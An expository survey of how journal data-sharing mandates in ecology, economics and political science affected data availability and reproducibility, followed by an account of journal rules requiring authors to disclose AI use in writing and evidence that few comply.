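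## Data-sharing rules in ecology, economics and political science

Biologists agreed early on a standard format for gene sequences and on where to deposit them. Most research data have no such standard. An ecologist's spreadsheet may have column headings that only the ecologist understands, and a political scientist's interview notes may identify the people interviewed. Journals in these fields mostly began to require data sharing later than the journals that publish gene sequences. Their rules differed from one journal to another, so researchers have been able to compare the effects.

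Many journals have no policy on data. Others recommend that authors put their data in a public archive or send them to anyone who asks. Journals with a mandate do not publish a paper until the authors have archived the data. Some of them also require a *data availability statement*, a short section of the paper that gives the location of the data, often with an accession number or a link. A few also run the authors' code on the data before publication, which political scientists call *verification*.

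### A joint policy in ecology and evolution

In early 2011 several journals in ecology and evolution adopted the Joint Data Archiving Policy, which required authors to put the data supporting their results in an appropriate public archive as a condition of publication. *Molecular Ecology*, *Evolution* and the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* applied it from January and *Heredity* from March. The journals acted together, as medical editors had when they required trial registration, so authors had fewer competing journals without the rule to turn to. Authors could deposit their data in Dryad, which had opened in 2010 as an archive for all kinds of ecological and evolutionary data.

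Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, compared four of the journals that adopted the policy with eight that had weaker rules or none. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at input data for STRUCTURE, a program that sorts organisms into populations by their genetic markers. This input is a simple table that anyone can upload in minutes. They chose papers from 2011 and 2012 that used the program. Where a journal had only just introduced its policy, they left out papers submitted before then. They searched the journals' supplements and online archives for the data behind each of the remaining 229 papers.

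| Journal's policy | Journals | Papers | Data online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 89 | 3 | 3% |
| Recommends archiving | 4 | 89 | 10 | 11% |
| Mandate, no statement in the paper | 2 | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Mandate and data availability statement | 2 | 35 | 34 | 97% |

Vines and colleagues reported that a mandate with a statement raised the odds of finding the data 974-fold, which other writers often repeat as "nearly 1,000-fold". Odds are successes divided by failures. At journals without a policy, 3 papers had their data online and 86 did not, so the odds were 3/86, or about 0.035. At journals with a mandate and a statement, the odds were 34 to 1, and 34 divided by 3/86 is about 974.

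The share of papers with data online was 97% instead of 3%, or about 29 times as high. These percentages are a better guide than the odds ratio to how often a reader would find the data. The odds ratio is far larger than 29 because odds rise steeply as the share of papers without data approaches zero. If one more of the 35 papers had lacked its data, the odds ratio would have halved to about 473, while the share with data would have fallen only to 94%. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval was therefore wide, from about 98 to 9,700.

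Data were online for 11% of papers in journals that recommended sharing and 3% in journals with no policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The wording of the recommendation also made little difference. *PLoS One* had a data policy of more than 1,000 words, and 6 of its 51 papers had their data online. The *Journal of Heredity* endorsed the principles of the joint policy but only encouraged authors to follow them, and none of its 12 papers did.

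The benefit of the statement is less certain than that of the mandate. Only two journals required one, and 28 of their 35 papers came from *Molecular Ecology*, where Vines was managing editor. An editor who cares enough about archiving to study it may also press authors harder to do it. Still, there is good reason to expect a statement to help, since it gives the editor one specific thing to look for. Vines also suggested on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that authors may share their data because they don't want to write that they won't. He thought a journal whose field was not ready for a mandate could start by requiring the statement alone.

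Some readers of the blog objected to the cost. One, who had worked for a US government group on digital data, argued that funders should decide which data to keep because they paid for the work, and that in some fields preparing and archiving data could take up to a third of a project's budget. Vines replied that senior researchers and chief editors, not publishers, had written the joint policy, and that for most projects archiving took hours or at most a few days. Vines and colleagues estimated that Dryad cost about $400,000 a year to run for 10,000 new datasets, or $40 each. That figure leaves out the authors' time, which another reader thought was the main burden. He had labelled his own recordings with a private code and guessed that making them usable by a stranger would have taken weeks.

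### Archived but unusable

Roche, Kruuk and colleagues (2015), in *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution*, checked whether other people could use the data that researchers had archived. They took 100 studies with data in Dryad from 2012 and 2013, published in seven journals with strong data-sharing policies, including *Evolution*, *Nature* and *Science*. They left out molecular studies, where sharing was already better established. They gave each dataset two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether it was complete enough to redo the paper's analyses in practice and one for how easily somebody else could reuse it.

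Of the 100 datasets, 56% were incomplete and therefore broke the journal's rule. Authors had stored 64% in a way that partly or entirely prevented reuse. Some had archived averages without the underlying measurements. Others had saved tables as PDF files, which a statistics program cannot easily read, or used unexplained colour coding and abbreviations.

Nearly 40% of the incomplete datasets lacked only a small part of the data, which suggests carelessness or inexperience more than resistance. Roche and colleagues noted that ecologists get little or no training in managing data, and they admitted mistakes in their own archives. They also noted that authors who fear competitors can archive data badly on purpose. The joint policy did not explicitly require reusable data, so the 64% measures the policy's effect, not compliance with it.

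The finding does not contradict the 97% in Vines and colleagues' table. They counted whether a file was there, for a type of data that is unusually hard to get wrong. Roche and colleagues opened the files, for types of data that are easy to get wrong, and looked only at papers with archived data. Most journals checked only that the paper had a statement and a working identifier, so an author could pass with a bad spreadsheet.

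Even the data availability statements were often weak. The PLOS journals have required them since March 2014. In *Journal data sharing policies are moving the scientific community towards greater openness*, Federer examined more than 45,000 PLOS articles published in the next 28 months. Only 18% of the statements pointed to a repository, which PLOS recommended, and over 70% said that the data were in the paper or its supplements. Federer's team did not check whether those papers contained the full data or only the usual summary tables. Some statements named a repository but gave no way of finding the dataset in it.

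### Economics: from promises to deposits

Economists want one another's data mainly to check published results. In 1975 the *Journal of Political Economy* required authors to give their data to any scholar who asked. From 1982 to 1984 the *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking* went further and asked authors for the data and code behind papers it had published or was about to publish. In 1986 William Dewald and colleagues found that only 8 of the 54 submitted datasets they examined were fit for replication (recounted in Hinz and Zigova 2025, *Replications and Research Data*).

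The *American Economic Review*, the field's leading journal, responded in 1986 with a policy that only required authors to supply data to researchers on request. B. D. McCullough and H. D. Vinod later tested this policy on the June 1999 issue and could not replicate half of its empirical articles, because the authors sent no files or incomplete ones. The banking journal had restarted its archive in 1996, but McCullough and colleagues found material there for only 57% of the empirical articles from the first few years.

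The *Review* responded by requiring authors, from its first issue of 2005, to deposit data and code on its website before it would publish their papers. A later check of articles from 2006 to 2008 found that researchers could replicate 79% without contacting the author. *Econometrica* also introduced a mandate in 2005, and the *Journal of Political Economy* followed in 2006. Like the leading medical journals, these three were prestigious enough to adopt mandates before other journals at little risk.

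Hinz and Zigova traced the policies of 110 leading journals in economics, business and finance. Ten had a data policy before 2006, and 85 had one by the end of 2022. Of those 85, 49 required data sharing and 36 only encouraged it. Sixteen of the 49 had at first only encouraged sharing, and the median time they took to require it was nine years.

They also counted how many empirical papers in each journal's first issue of 2022 came with data, or with an official exemption and instructions for getting the data. The average share was 4.5% at journals without a policy and 13% at journals that encouraged sharing. Of 46 journals with a mandate, 22 had full compliance, 15 had partial compliance and nine had none. A single issue is a small sample, and a new mandate might not yet have applied to papers accepted earlier. This may partly explain why journals whose policy was less than five years old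 averaged 12%, against 57% to 65% for older policies. Lack of enforcement could also explain why some journals with mandates had no compliance.

Hinz and Zigova then tested whether the policies increased replication, as economists wanted. They compared the number of each journal's articles that somebody later replicated, before and after it adopted a policy. On average a policy brought one additional replicated article every five years, and most of the gain came from mandates. The five most prestigious journals gained almost seven. That is a small increase for thousands of data deposits, but the policies may also lead authors to check their files more carefully before publication, because they know strangers can open them.

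### The data editor

In 2018 the American Economic Association, which publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other journals, appointed the economist Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor. Vilhuber (2025) explains in *Reproducibility Tutorial* that the Association publishes a paper only if the authors clearly document the data and code and other people can also get access to them. The Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires even authors whose raw data are confidential to hand over the programs that turned those data into the dataset they analysed.

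Since September 2019, a team at Cornell University has checked these packages before publication. Most checkers are undergraduates, whom Vilhuber trains for about 20 hours. They try to run the code, compare its output with the paper and write a report on what the authors need to fix. Most papers need at most two rounds. The American Economic Association's *Impacts of AEA data editing* counts about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports by 201 undergraduates. The team now handles about 400 articles a year.

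Journals skipped this step when they checked only for an accession number or a link. It is also expensive. The Association pays the students, Cornell contributes computing time and tuition waivers, and Vilhuber expects the budget to shrink. About ten data editors, mostly at journals that learned societies support, meet every month to agree on common procedures. Small journals without a society's support would struggle to copy the arrangement.

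It is hard to measure whether checking improves results beyond what a mandate achieves, because studies use different samples and standards. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 papers from 2022 and 2023 in 12 prestigious journals, 79 of them in economics. All the journals had a data policy and most had a data editor. More than 85% of the papers' results were the same when other researchers reran the analysis. That is higher than the 79% for the *American Economic Review* in 2006 to 2008 and the half for 1999, but the earlier checks covered only one journal, and the 2026 study deliberately chose journals that enforced their rules.

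The same project found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. A checker who reruns faulty code will get the published faulty result and approve it. Only about 30% of the packages included the raw data and the code for cleaning them, so outsiders often could not examine the steps where many mistakes happen.

Confidential data also limit what data-sharing rules can achieve. *An Empirical Assessment of Data Sharing and Computational Reproducibility in Sociology* (Ikeuchi and Imai, 2026) summarises a 2024 study of *Management Science*, a business journal. Reviewers fully or largely reproduced 95% of the articles for which they could get the data and software, but 68% when articles with proprietary or restricted data were also counted. A journal can refuse papers that rely on a company's sales records, but its rules can't make the company release them.

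### Political science: mandates and checks

In *Replication, Replication* (1995), the political scientist Gary King complained that his field's norms did not encourage researchers to make replication possible and sometimes did not even permit it. He addressed his suggestions to teachers, graduate programmes, reviewers, funders, editors and others. Two decades later, the evidence suggested that editors were the most effective of these groups at changing practice.

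In *How Are We Doing?*, Key (2016) looked for the data and code behind all 494 quantitative articles that six leading journals published in 2013 and 2014. She followed the directions in each article and searched the web when those didn't lead to the files.

| Journal's policy | Data and code | Nothing available |
|---|---|---|
| Editors check the analysis before publication | 83% | 10% |
| Authors must deposit files with the journal | 88% | 7% |
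| Authors must say where the files are | 43% | 47% |
| Authors expected to share, with no directions required | 28% | 68% |

Key reported that a mandate made it 24 times more likely that an article had any material available. As in Vines and colleagues' study, the figure makes sense as a ratio of odds. Material was available for 93% of articles under compulsory deposit and 32% under the weakest policy, so the share was about three times as high. An article's age made no significant difference, so authors were not gradually sharing material after publication, and newer articles were no more likely to come with data despite the field's discussion of replication.

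Authors' own websites were a poor substitute for an archive. Of 107 articles that linked to an author's website, only 21 linked directly to a full set of files. Most linked to a home page, and 56% of those pages gave no way to reach the data. Key doubted that the authors meant to mislead anyone.

Checking did no better than compulsory deposit in Key's table, so she advised journals to require deposit and save themselves the labour of checking. Her evidence on this point was thin, since only 29 articles had been through a check, all at one journal, *International Organization*. She also downloaded the files without opening or running them, so she did not measure whether they were usable, which is what checks are supposed to improve.

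Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, ran the replication packages of 384 papers published in three top political science journals between 2010 and 2025, eight per journal per year. They used Anthropic's language model Claude to fetch each package, get the code working and direct programs that compared the output with the paper's regression tables. A paper passed if its main estimates matched. The share of fully reproducible papers was 29.6% before the journals adopted a new transparency policy in 2015 or 2016, and 79.8% afterwards.

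Xu and Yang attribute the improvement to the requirement to archive data and, especially, to the checks that some journals added. Their figures support the role of archiving better than the role of checks. Where a package was available, 237 of 251 papers (94%) were fully reproducible regardless of year, and nearly all the failures came from missing or restricted data. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the files. Checks may have helped indirectly, because authors who know that someone will run their code have to hand over everything it needs. The three journals also changed their rules within about a year of one another, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the policy from other changes in the field.

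Key thought only well-staffed journals could check the files. If software can do most of the checking, the cost that kept journals from doing it may fall sharply.

### The dispute over interviews and field notes

The policy that Xu and Yang studied began as an American Political Science Association initiative called Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT). The Association put DA-RT's principles into its ethics code. In 2014 the editors of 27 journals signed a statement promising that, by 15 January 2016, they would require authors to make the data they cite available in a trusted digital repository when the paper appears. *Data Policies of Highly-Ranked Social Science Journals* describes this as one of several efforts by professional associations to push journals towards stronger policies.

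Many political scientists interview officials or rebels, live in a village, or read documents in archives instead of working with datasets. As the deadline approached, opponents circulated a petition to delay the policy. Jeffrey Isaac, the editor of *Perspectives on Politics*, refused to adopt the policy but did not sign the petition. In a December 2015 essay, he argued for a broader idea of what makes political science public.

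One objection was that sharing data could expose the people being studied. A transcript that lets a reader check an interpretation may also let the police identify the speaker, and removing every identifying detail can leave nothing worth checking. Researchers had often promised confidentiality, sometimes because a review board required it. Another objection was that some data can't be separated from their interpretation. Ikeuchi and Imai describe the same difficulty in sociology, where ethnographers interpret their material as they gather it, so there is no separate stage of analysis for somebody else to rerun. Sharing also meant preparing hundreds of pages of notes for strangers, work that statistical researchers with a tidy file did not face.

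Supporters replied that openness served qualitative work too, because readers of any study need to know what its claims rest on. Arthur Lupia and Colin Elman, who led the initiative, wrote that sharing "fuels a culture of openness that promotes effective knowledge transfer". The statement also let editors exempt confidential material. This addressed the worry about informants in principle, but a researcher could spend years in the field and then depend on an editor's judgement. *Editors Note*, by the editors of *Political Analysis*, argued that the journal's policy was working well. By September 2015 its archive held material from 248 studies, and readers had downloaded it more than 19,000 times. But *Political Analysis* publishes statistical methods, so its success is weak evidence that such a policy would work for interview research.

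Neither side could point to much evidence on qualitative work. As a compromise, some archives let approved researchers read sensitive material under supervision, but these cost money and need staff. The objectors had a strong case against a uniform rule but a weaker one against having any rule at all, because a political scientist with a public opinion survey has none of the problems they described.

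Each journal interpreted the statement for itself, and the rule took hold mainly in the kinds of research it suited. Critics complained, much as social scientists had about review boards, that the rule was designed around another kind of research. This time they objected before the deadline, and the exemptions let editors accommodate them.

### "Available on request"

Authors who do not want to archive their data can often write that the data are available on request. This sounds cooperative and takes no work, and nobody at the journal can tell whether it is true. Several groups of researchers have tested such statements by requesting the data.

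Vines and colleagues emailed authors at two journals that recommended sharing, up to three times in three weeks, and got 34 of 57 datasets (59%), which took about eight days on average to arrive. Nobody replied for 29% of the papers, one author had already lost the data, and some were annoyed, particularly when the emails mentioned the journal's policy. Earlier teams did worse, receiving 26% of the datasets they requested for 141 psychology articles and 1 of 10 from authors in two medical journals. Vines and colleagues also sent their requests only about a year after publication, and the chance of success falls as authors change jobs, leave science or throw out old computers.

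Political scientists did about as well as the biologists. *Data Access, Transparency, and Replication* (2018), a summary at Political Science Now, covers every 2015 article in three journals on elections and parties, none of which had a binding data-sharing policy. Slightly more than half of the authors shared their data. In about a quarter of those cases, the files were so badly organised that replication was impossible, and in about 5% the results differed significantly from the published ones.

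The worst figure comes from a 2015 study by Young and Horvath, which Ikeuchi and Imai cite. More than three-quarters of the sociologists who had written that their data were available on request declined to provide them, often giving reasons unrelated to law or confidentiality.

These results complicate Vines's suggestion that requiring a statement might be enough to shame authors into sharing data. It could work if authors had to either say where the data are or admit that they refused to share them, but "available upon request" sounds like sharing and so removes the embarrassment. *Social Forces*, a leading sociology journal, has required a statement since 2023 and accepts that wording. A reader can expose an empty promise to share data by emailing the author, but cannot expose a false statement about AI use that way.

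### Where the rules stand in 2026

Ikeuchi and Imai compare their audit with recent ones in neighbouring fields. The audits define sharing somewhat differently, so small gaps between their results mean little.

| Field and journals | Years of articles | Share with public data or files |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, leading journals | recent | nearly 100% |
| Political science, top quarter of journals | 2022 | 74% |
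| Political science, all journals | 2022 | 31% |
| Psychology, whole field | 2022 | 14% |
| Sociology, three leading journals | 2019–2024 | 10% |

In political science, the rule has become normal among quantitative researchers who publish in the most prestigious journals, but not in lower-ranked ones. Rainey and colleagues, who produced the two political science figures in 2025, found that only 13% of quantitative articles in the lower half of the ranking pointed readers to data and code. The share across the whole field had still risen from about 12% in 2014.

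Sociology is a useful contrast because its professional association has endorsed data sharing for years. The American Sociological Association's ethics code describes sharing as an integral part of a research plan, but leaves it to individual researchers to act on this. A 2023 review of 11 sociology journals found one that required sharing. Ikeuchi and Imai examined 730 articles in the three leading journals. None of the 140 qualitative studies came with a public package, but neither did most of the statistical ones, so the difficulty of sharing interviews explains only part of the gap. More than half of the 72 packages they examined closely lacked something essential. At the *American Sociological Review*, 23% of articles came with a package, while an earlier audit found accessible data for 31% of the journal's empirical articles from 2012 and 2013. The two audits may have counted differently,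 but they show no sign of progress.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) studied a broader sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They obtained the original data for only 24%, even after emailing the papers' authors. The figure was 16% at journals with no sharing requirement, 88% at those that required data, 66% at those that required both data and code, and 100% at those that also ran their own checks.

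Miske and colleagues reproduced the published numbers exactly for about 40% of the papers they could test from journals with no data-sharing requirement, and for 65% to 72% of those from journals with one. Exact matches were no more common at journals that ran checks than at those that only required deposit, but just two of the 62 journals ran checks in 2018. The journals with requirements were mostly in economics and political science, where researchers may have been more careful with their files anyway. For that reason, Miske and colleagues treat the link between policy and reproducibility as a hypothesis.

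Between 2018 and mid-2025, the share of the 62 journals requiring authors to share data rose from 27% to 52%, and the share running their own checks rose from 3% to 19%. Outside economics and political science, the share with any such requirement rose from 7% to 43%. Nobody has measured compliance with most of these newer rules. In economics, where mandates are oldest, journals usually had a policy for more than five years before most of their authors complied.

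## Journal rules on disclosing AI use

Journals' rules on AI depend on what authors choose to disclose, because readers often can't check whether a chatbot drafted a paper the way they can check whether its data are in an archive. Editors wrote the first of these rules within three months of ChatGPT's release.

### From a ban to a declaration

In January 2023 Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, banned text, figures and images made with ChatGPT or other AI tools. Authors already had to certify that their work was original, and Thorp considered ChatGPT's text plagiarised from ChatGPT, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the penalty clause, which treated violations as scientific misconduct, like altering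 images. Springer Nature and Elsevier, two of the largest academic publishers, allowed AI text if authors disclosed it.

The organisations that advise editors also preferred disclosure. On 13 February, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. It said authors who used AI for writing, images or data analysis must name the tool in the methods section and explain how they used it. In May, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members had made trial registration a condition of publication in 2005, asked journals to require disclosure in both the cover letter and the manuscript, as American Nurse reported.

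Thorp dropped the ban on 16 November 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), the new rule let authors use AI in their research and writing if they disclosed it in the cover letter and acknowledgments and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, said they had started with a restrictive rule while they waited to see what scientists would accept, and they cited changes made by the ICMJE and other editors' bodies. With trial registration, the most prestigious journals had moved first and many others had hesitated to follow. On AI, a prestigious publisher was stricter than its competitors for ten months and then adopted their rule.

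Some journals simply copied. The AI policy of the *Journal of World Prehistory*, an archaeology journal, repeats COPE's sentence on disclosure word for word.

### How widely journals adopted the rule

The fullest evidence comes from a 2026 study by He and Bu in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They examined 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their subject by citations. They classified each journal's rules on AI writing with the help of two language models and settled disagreements by hand. In January 2025, 3,556 journals required disclosure and 1,529 had no rule that they could identify. Another 27, including the *Annals of Mathematics*, prohibited AI writing, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure.

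By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share that did to about 85%. Leading economics journals took more than three decades to get nearly as far with their data policies.

### Estimating AI text across a group of papers

He and Bu examined whether the rules had changed how people write by estimating the amount of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their method relies on language models using certain words, such as "intricate", more often than people do. If many authors start using these models, those words become more common across the literature.

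Suppose, with invented numbers, that "intricate" appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by AI. In a particular month it appears in 3% of all abstracts. If α is the fraction of abstracts that AI wrote, then

3% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 11%

and α is 0.2, or 20%. He and Bu made the same kind of calculation with all the adjectives in a group of abstracts, choosing the value of α that made the observed mixture of adjectives most likely.

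The calculation cannot identify which abstracts AI wrote. If there were 1,000 abstracts that month, AI wrote 200 of them, and 22 of those contain "intricate". People wrote the other 800, and 8 of those contain it. An editor who accused every author who used the word would be wrong in 8 of 30 cases and would miss 178 of the 200 abstracts by AI. Checking for hundreds of words instead of one reduces the errors, but a single abstract contains too few adjectives to be sure whether AI wrote it.

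The example also treats each abstract as written entirely by people or entirely by AI, but an estimate of 20% could mean that AI wrote a fifth of the abstracts or a fifth of the sentences in every abstract. He and Bu's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many authors used AI. If many authors used it lightly, the share who used it could easily be higher than the estimate.

The estimate held up when He and Bu measured the trend in other ways. A count of 110 words typical of AI and a comparison of word frequencies with those of 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, both followed it closely. ZeroGPT, an online detector, agreed less well, perhaps because such tools miss lightly edited text. In full papers, the average number of AI-typical words stayed at about 15 from 2020 to 2022 and had passed 30 by 2025.

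### Equal growth with and without a policy

AI writing rose steeply from 2023 in every group that He and Bu examined. It grew fastest in the physical sciences, in journals that publish mostly open-access papers, and among authors in countries where English is not the main language, especially China. Growth was similar in journals with and without an AI policy. The monthly average, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.72).

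The test compared only a few dozen monthly figures for each group, so it could have missed a modest effect. More seriously, He and Bu concede that they did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. They therefore count a journal that introduced one in December 2024 as having a policy throughout 2023, when its authors had no rule to follow. If policies did slow AI writing, including those earlier months would hide some of the effect. Papers also take months to go from submission to publication, so the newest rules had hardly any time to affect published papers.

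The method also could not separate polishing, which nearly all of the policies permitted, from having AI write the text, which some did not. Authors who obeyed a rule allowing only polishing would raise the estimate, as might authors who broke it. He and Bu also accept that the method may mistake the formulaic style of some technical fields, or the habits of people writing in a second language, for AI. The parallel growth is therefore good evidence that the policies did not deter authors from using AI, but little evidence of whether they kept to the permitted uses.

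### Seventy-six disclosures

Counting disclosures tests the rules more directly. He and Bu obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023. They searched the methods and acknowledgments for mentions of AI tools, and had a language model separate statements about writing from descriptions of AI used in experiments. They found 76 papers that disclosed AI help with the writing.

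The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. That is an increase from about one paper to fewer than 20, so the rise is real but tiny. At the end of the period, the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate. He and Bu take this to mean that one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it, which would put compliance at roughly 2.5%. Compliance was even lower if many authors used AI lightly.

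Two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is weak evidence for He and Bu's suggestion that policies may be guiding some researchers towards openness. About 70% of the journals had a policy, so if papers were spread evenly across journals, about 70% of the disclosures would have appeared in those journals even if the policies had no effect.

The search will have missed some disclosures because certain journals ask for them in the cover letter or submission system, which readers never see. Two-thirds of the full texts also came from journals that are almost entirely open access, because those papers were easier to download. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 40 to one.

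Disclosure was more common, though still infrequent, in a count made at submission. *From policing authors to stewarding science*, a 2026 review by Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues, cites a study in which 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 biomedical journals disclosed AI use. In surveys, 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI. If those rates apply to the researchers who submitted these manuscripts, between 8% and 11% of those who used AI disclosed it.

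He and Bu followed the rule themselves. Their paper has a long statement naming the models they used to classify policies, find disclosures and polish some of the language.

### What researchers tell surveys

Researchers describe themselves as more open than the papers suggest. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which about a third of researchers said they had never disclosed their AI use when publishing. That implies the rest had disclosed it at least once or had nothing to disclose. Survey respondents may be unusually conscientious, and some may remember a tick-box on a submission form as a disclosure. The papers He and Bu examined are also older than the survey.

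Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025) surveyed digital humanists, who use computers to study subjects such as literature and history. Respondents thought it important to disclose the use of generative AI but seldom did so, and they disagreed about which activities most needed disclosing. Most wanted institutions to set the rules instead of leaving the decision to individuals.

Oxford University Press found the same gap in its 2026 survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide. Support for disclosure was strong, but 74% were unclear about the requirements and 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work, as Heaton reported. Nearly half of journal authors did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026).

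Only 36% of the respondents kept a record of their AI use while doing the research. The others would find it hard to give *Science* the full prompt months later.

### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits and translates researchers' papers, has trained more than 30,000 researchers in Europe on using AI and often asks them whether they report using it to journals. In an article for The Scholarly Kitchen, he wrote that fear is the main reason they don't. A submission passes through several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. Staiman also wrote that researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not their colleagues'.

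Authors also don't know which uses of AI they should disclose. Staiman asked whether researchers should report using AI to find literature for an introduction, rephrase part of a discussion, or come up with the research question, and noted that most guidelines don't go into such detail. One early-career researcher made his own rule not to disclose AI use that only sped up a task he could have done himself. Others may not notice that they are using AI, since companies have built it into search engines and word processors.

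It is also unclear where researchers should disclose AI use. In its original statement, COPE asks for a description in the methods section. The ICMJE added the cover letter in its 2023 guidance, and some journals want a separate appendix with screenshots of the AI conversation. Staiman estimated that a proper disclosure could take hours.

Some researchers see AI writing as a kind of plagiarism, so they concentrate on hiding it. Staiman's company was receiving more and more requests to remove traces of AI from texts that AI had written or translated. Heaton quotes a respondent to the Oxford survey who gave uncertainty as the reason for hiding it: "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable". In this case, an unclear rule may have led to less openness than having no rule.

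Finally, authors know that journals aren't checking whether they disclose AI use. Some machine-learning conferences have rejected papers for breaking their AI rules, but the researchers Staiman met had seen undisclosed use at journals go unchallenged. He still advised publishers against buying software to detect AI text, because he considered it unreliable and thought it would strengthen the belief that AI help with writing is forbidden, when most journals allow it.

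Some critics judge authors more harshly. He and Bu described researchers' hesitation as a "cautious approach", but Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that nondisclosure was "a lie" and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. His comparison fits authors who know the rule and break it better than it fits the 74% who don't know what the rule requires.

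### Whether honesty costs trust

Experiments suggest that authors have reason to fear disclosing AI use. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations, including professors, supervisors, analysts and investment funds, that had or had not disclosed using AI. Participants consistently put less trust in those who disclosed. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference, and softer wording did not remove the effect. But participants trusted AI users even less when somebody else exposed them.

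*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, 2025) reports a similar penalty at work, based on four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to consider them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and others did judge AI users that way.

Neither set of experiments tested reviewers reading a manuscript. A reviewer has the whole paper to judge, so an AI disclosure in the acknowledgments might matter less than it did to participants who knew little else about the person. Or it might matter more, because reviewers are looking for reasons to reject.

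The finding on exposure seems to favour honesty, but only if exposure is likely, and for most authors it probably isn't.

### Publishers rewrite their rules

In 2026 several publishers and editors' bodies replaced their short early policies on AI with longer ones. The ICMJE added a separate section on AI to its recommendations in January (ICMJE 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* now asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, at any stage of the process. In August the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, published a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, with reasons for the prohibitions (NISO, *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors*, 2026). RheumNow reports that the JAMA Network requires disclosure in the acknowledgments.

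Springer Nature's new framework, announced on 10 September, has three levels. *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* explains that the question is now how an author used AI instead of whether. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) describes each level:

| Level | Examples | What the author must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Polishing language, cleaning data, comparing methodological options | Nothing compulsory, though disclosure "enhances trust and transparency" |
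| Amber | Suggesting methods, drafting explanatory summaries, extensive copy editing | Check the output and disclose |
| Red | Fabricating data, presenting AI's conclusions as human work, having a chatbot do the peer review | Not permitted |

This is a clear improvement on a bare instruction to disclose, since it gives examples authors can recognise. The borders between the categories are still hard to find. An author who asks a chatbot to compare two statistical methods is in the green category, but moves into amber if the chatbot recommends one of them. Polishing also moves into amber at some unstated point, when it becomes extensive copy editing. Authors who want to avoid trouble could disclose everything, but the experiments on trust suggest that people would then trust them less.

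Oxford University Press revised its guidelines on the same day as Springer Nature's announcement. It asks authors to disclose any "significant" use of AI, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, only encourages authors to be transparent, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026). Springer's previous rule, on the page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, did not require authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing.

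An author who has used a chatbot to correct the English in a paper would have to disclose this under the ICMJE's recommendations. The same author might as well disclose it at Springer Nature, would be welcome to at IOP, and at Oxford would have to decide whether the use was significant. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who compared the policies of 11 medical journals and the two editors' bodies, concluded that disclosure had become "a shared norm without a shared operational standard". This is accurate about what journals ask for but overstates what researchers do, since so few authors disclose.

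Philosophers have been more cautious. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published a deliberately restrictive policy on 7 October 2026. The editors note that neither academia nor philosophy has reached a consensus on the proper use of AI, and they argue that a rule that is too strict does less harm than one that is too lax (BJPS 2026). They expect to change the policy once the discipline reaches a consensus. They also see philosophy as work done "by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding, which gives them a reason to object to AI writing even when every sentence is correct.

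New rules were still appearing in December, when *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) announced changes at the PLOS journals.

### The case against declaring routine use

Many researchers doubt that ordinary AI help with writing needs to be declared. Staiman noted that for early adopters, documenting AI use was becoming like documenting every Google search. Some of his readers went further. A reviewer who had recently rejected three weak manuscripts full of fluent but empty English still thought publishers should judge a paper on its quality and ignore how it was written. Another reader argued that authors are responsible for every word anyway and cannot blame a chatbot for mistakes.

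Some editors have reached a similar conclusion for practical reasons. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, one of the two journals with an open policy in He and Bu's sample, does not ask authors about AI because its office cannot screen for it consistently. A disclosure rule that nobody can check burdens only honest authors.

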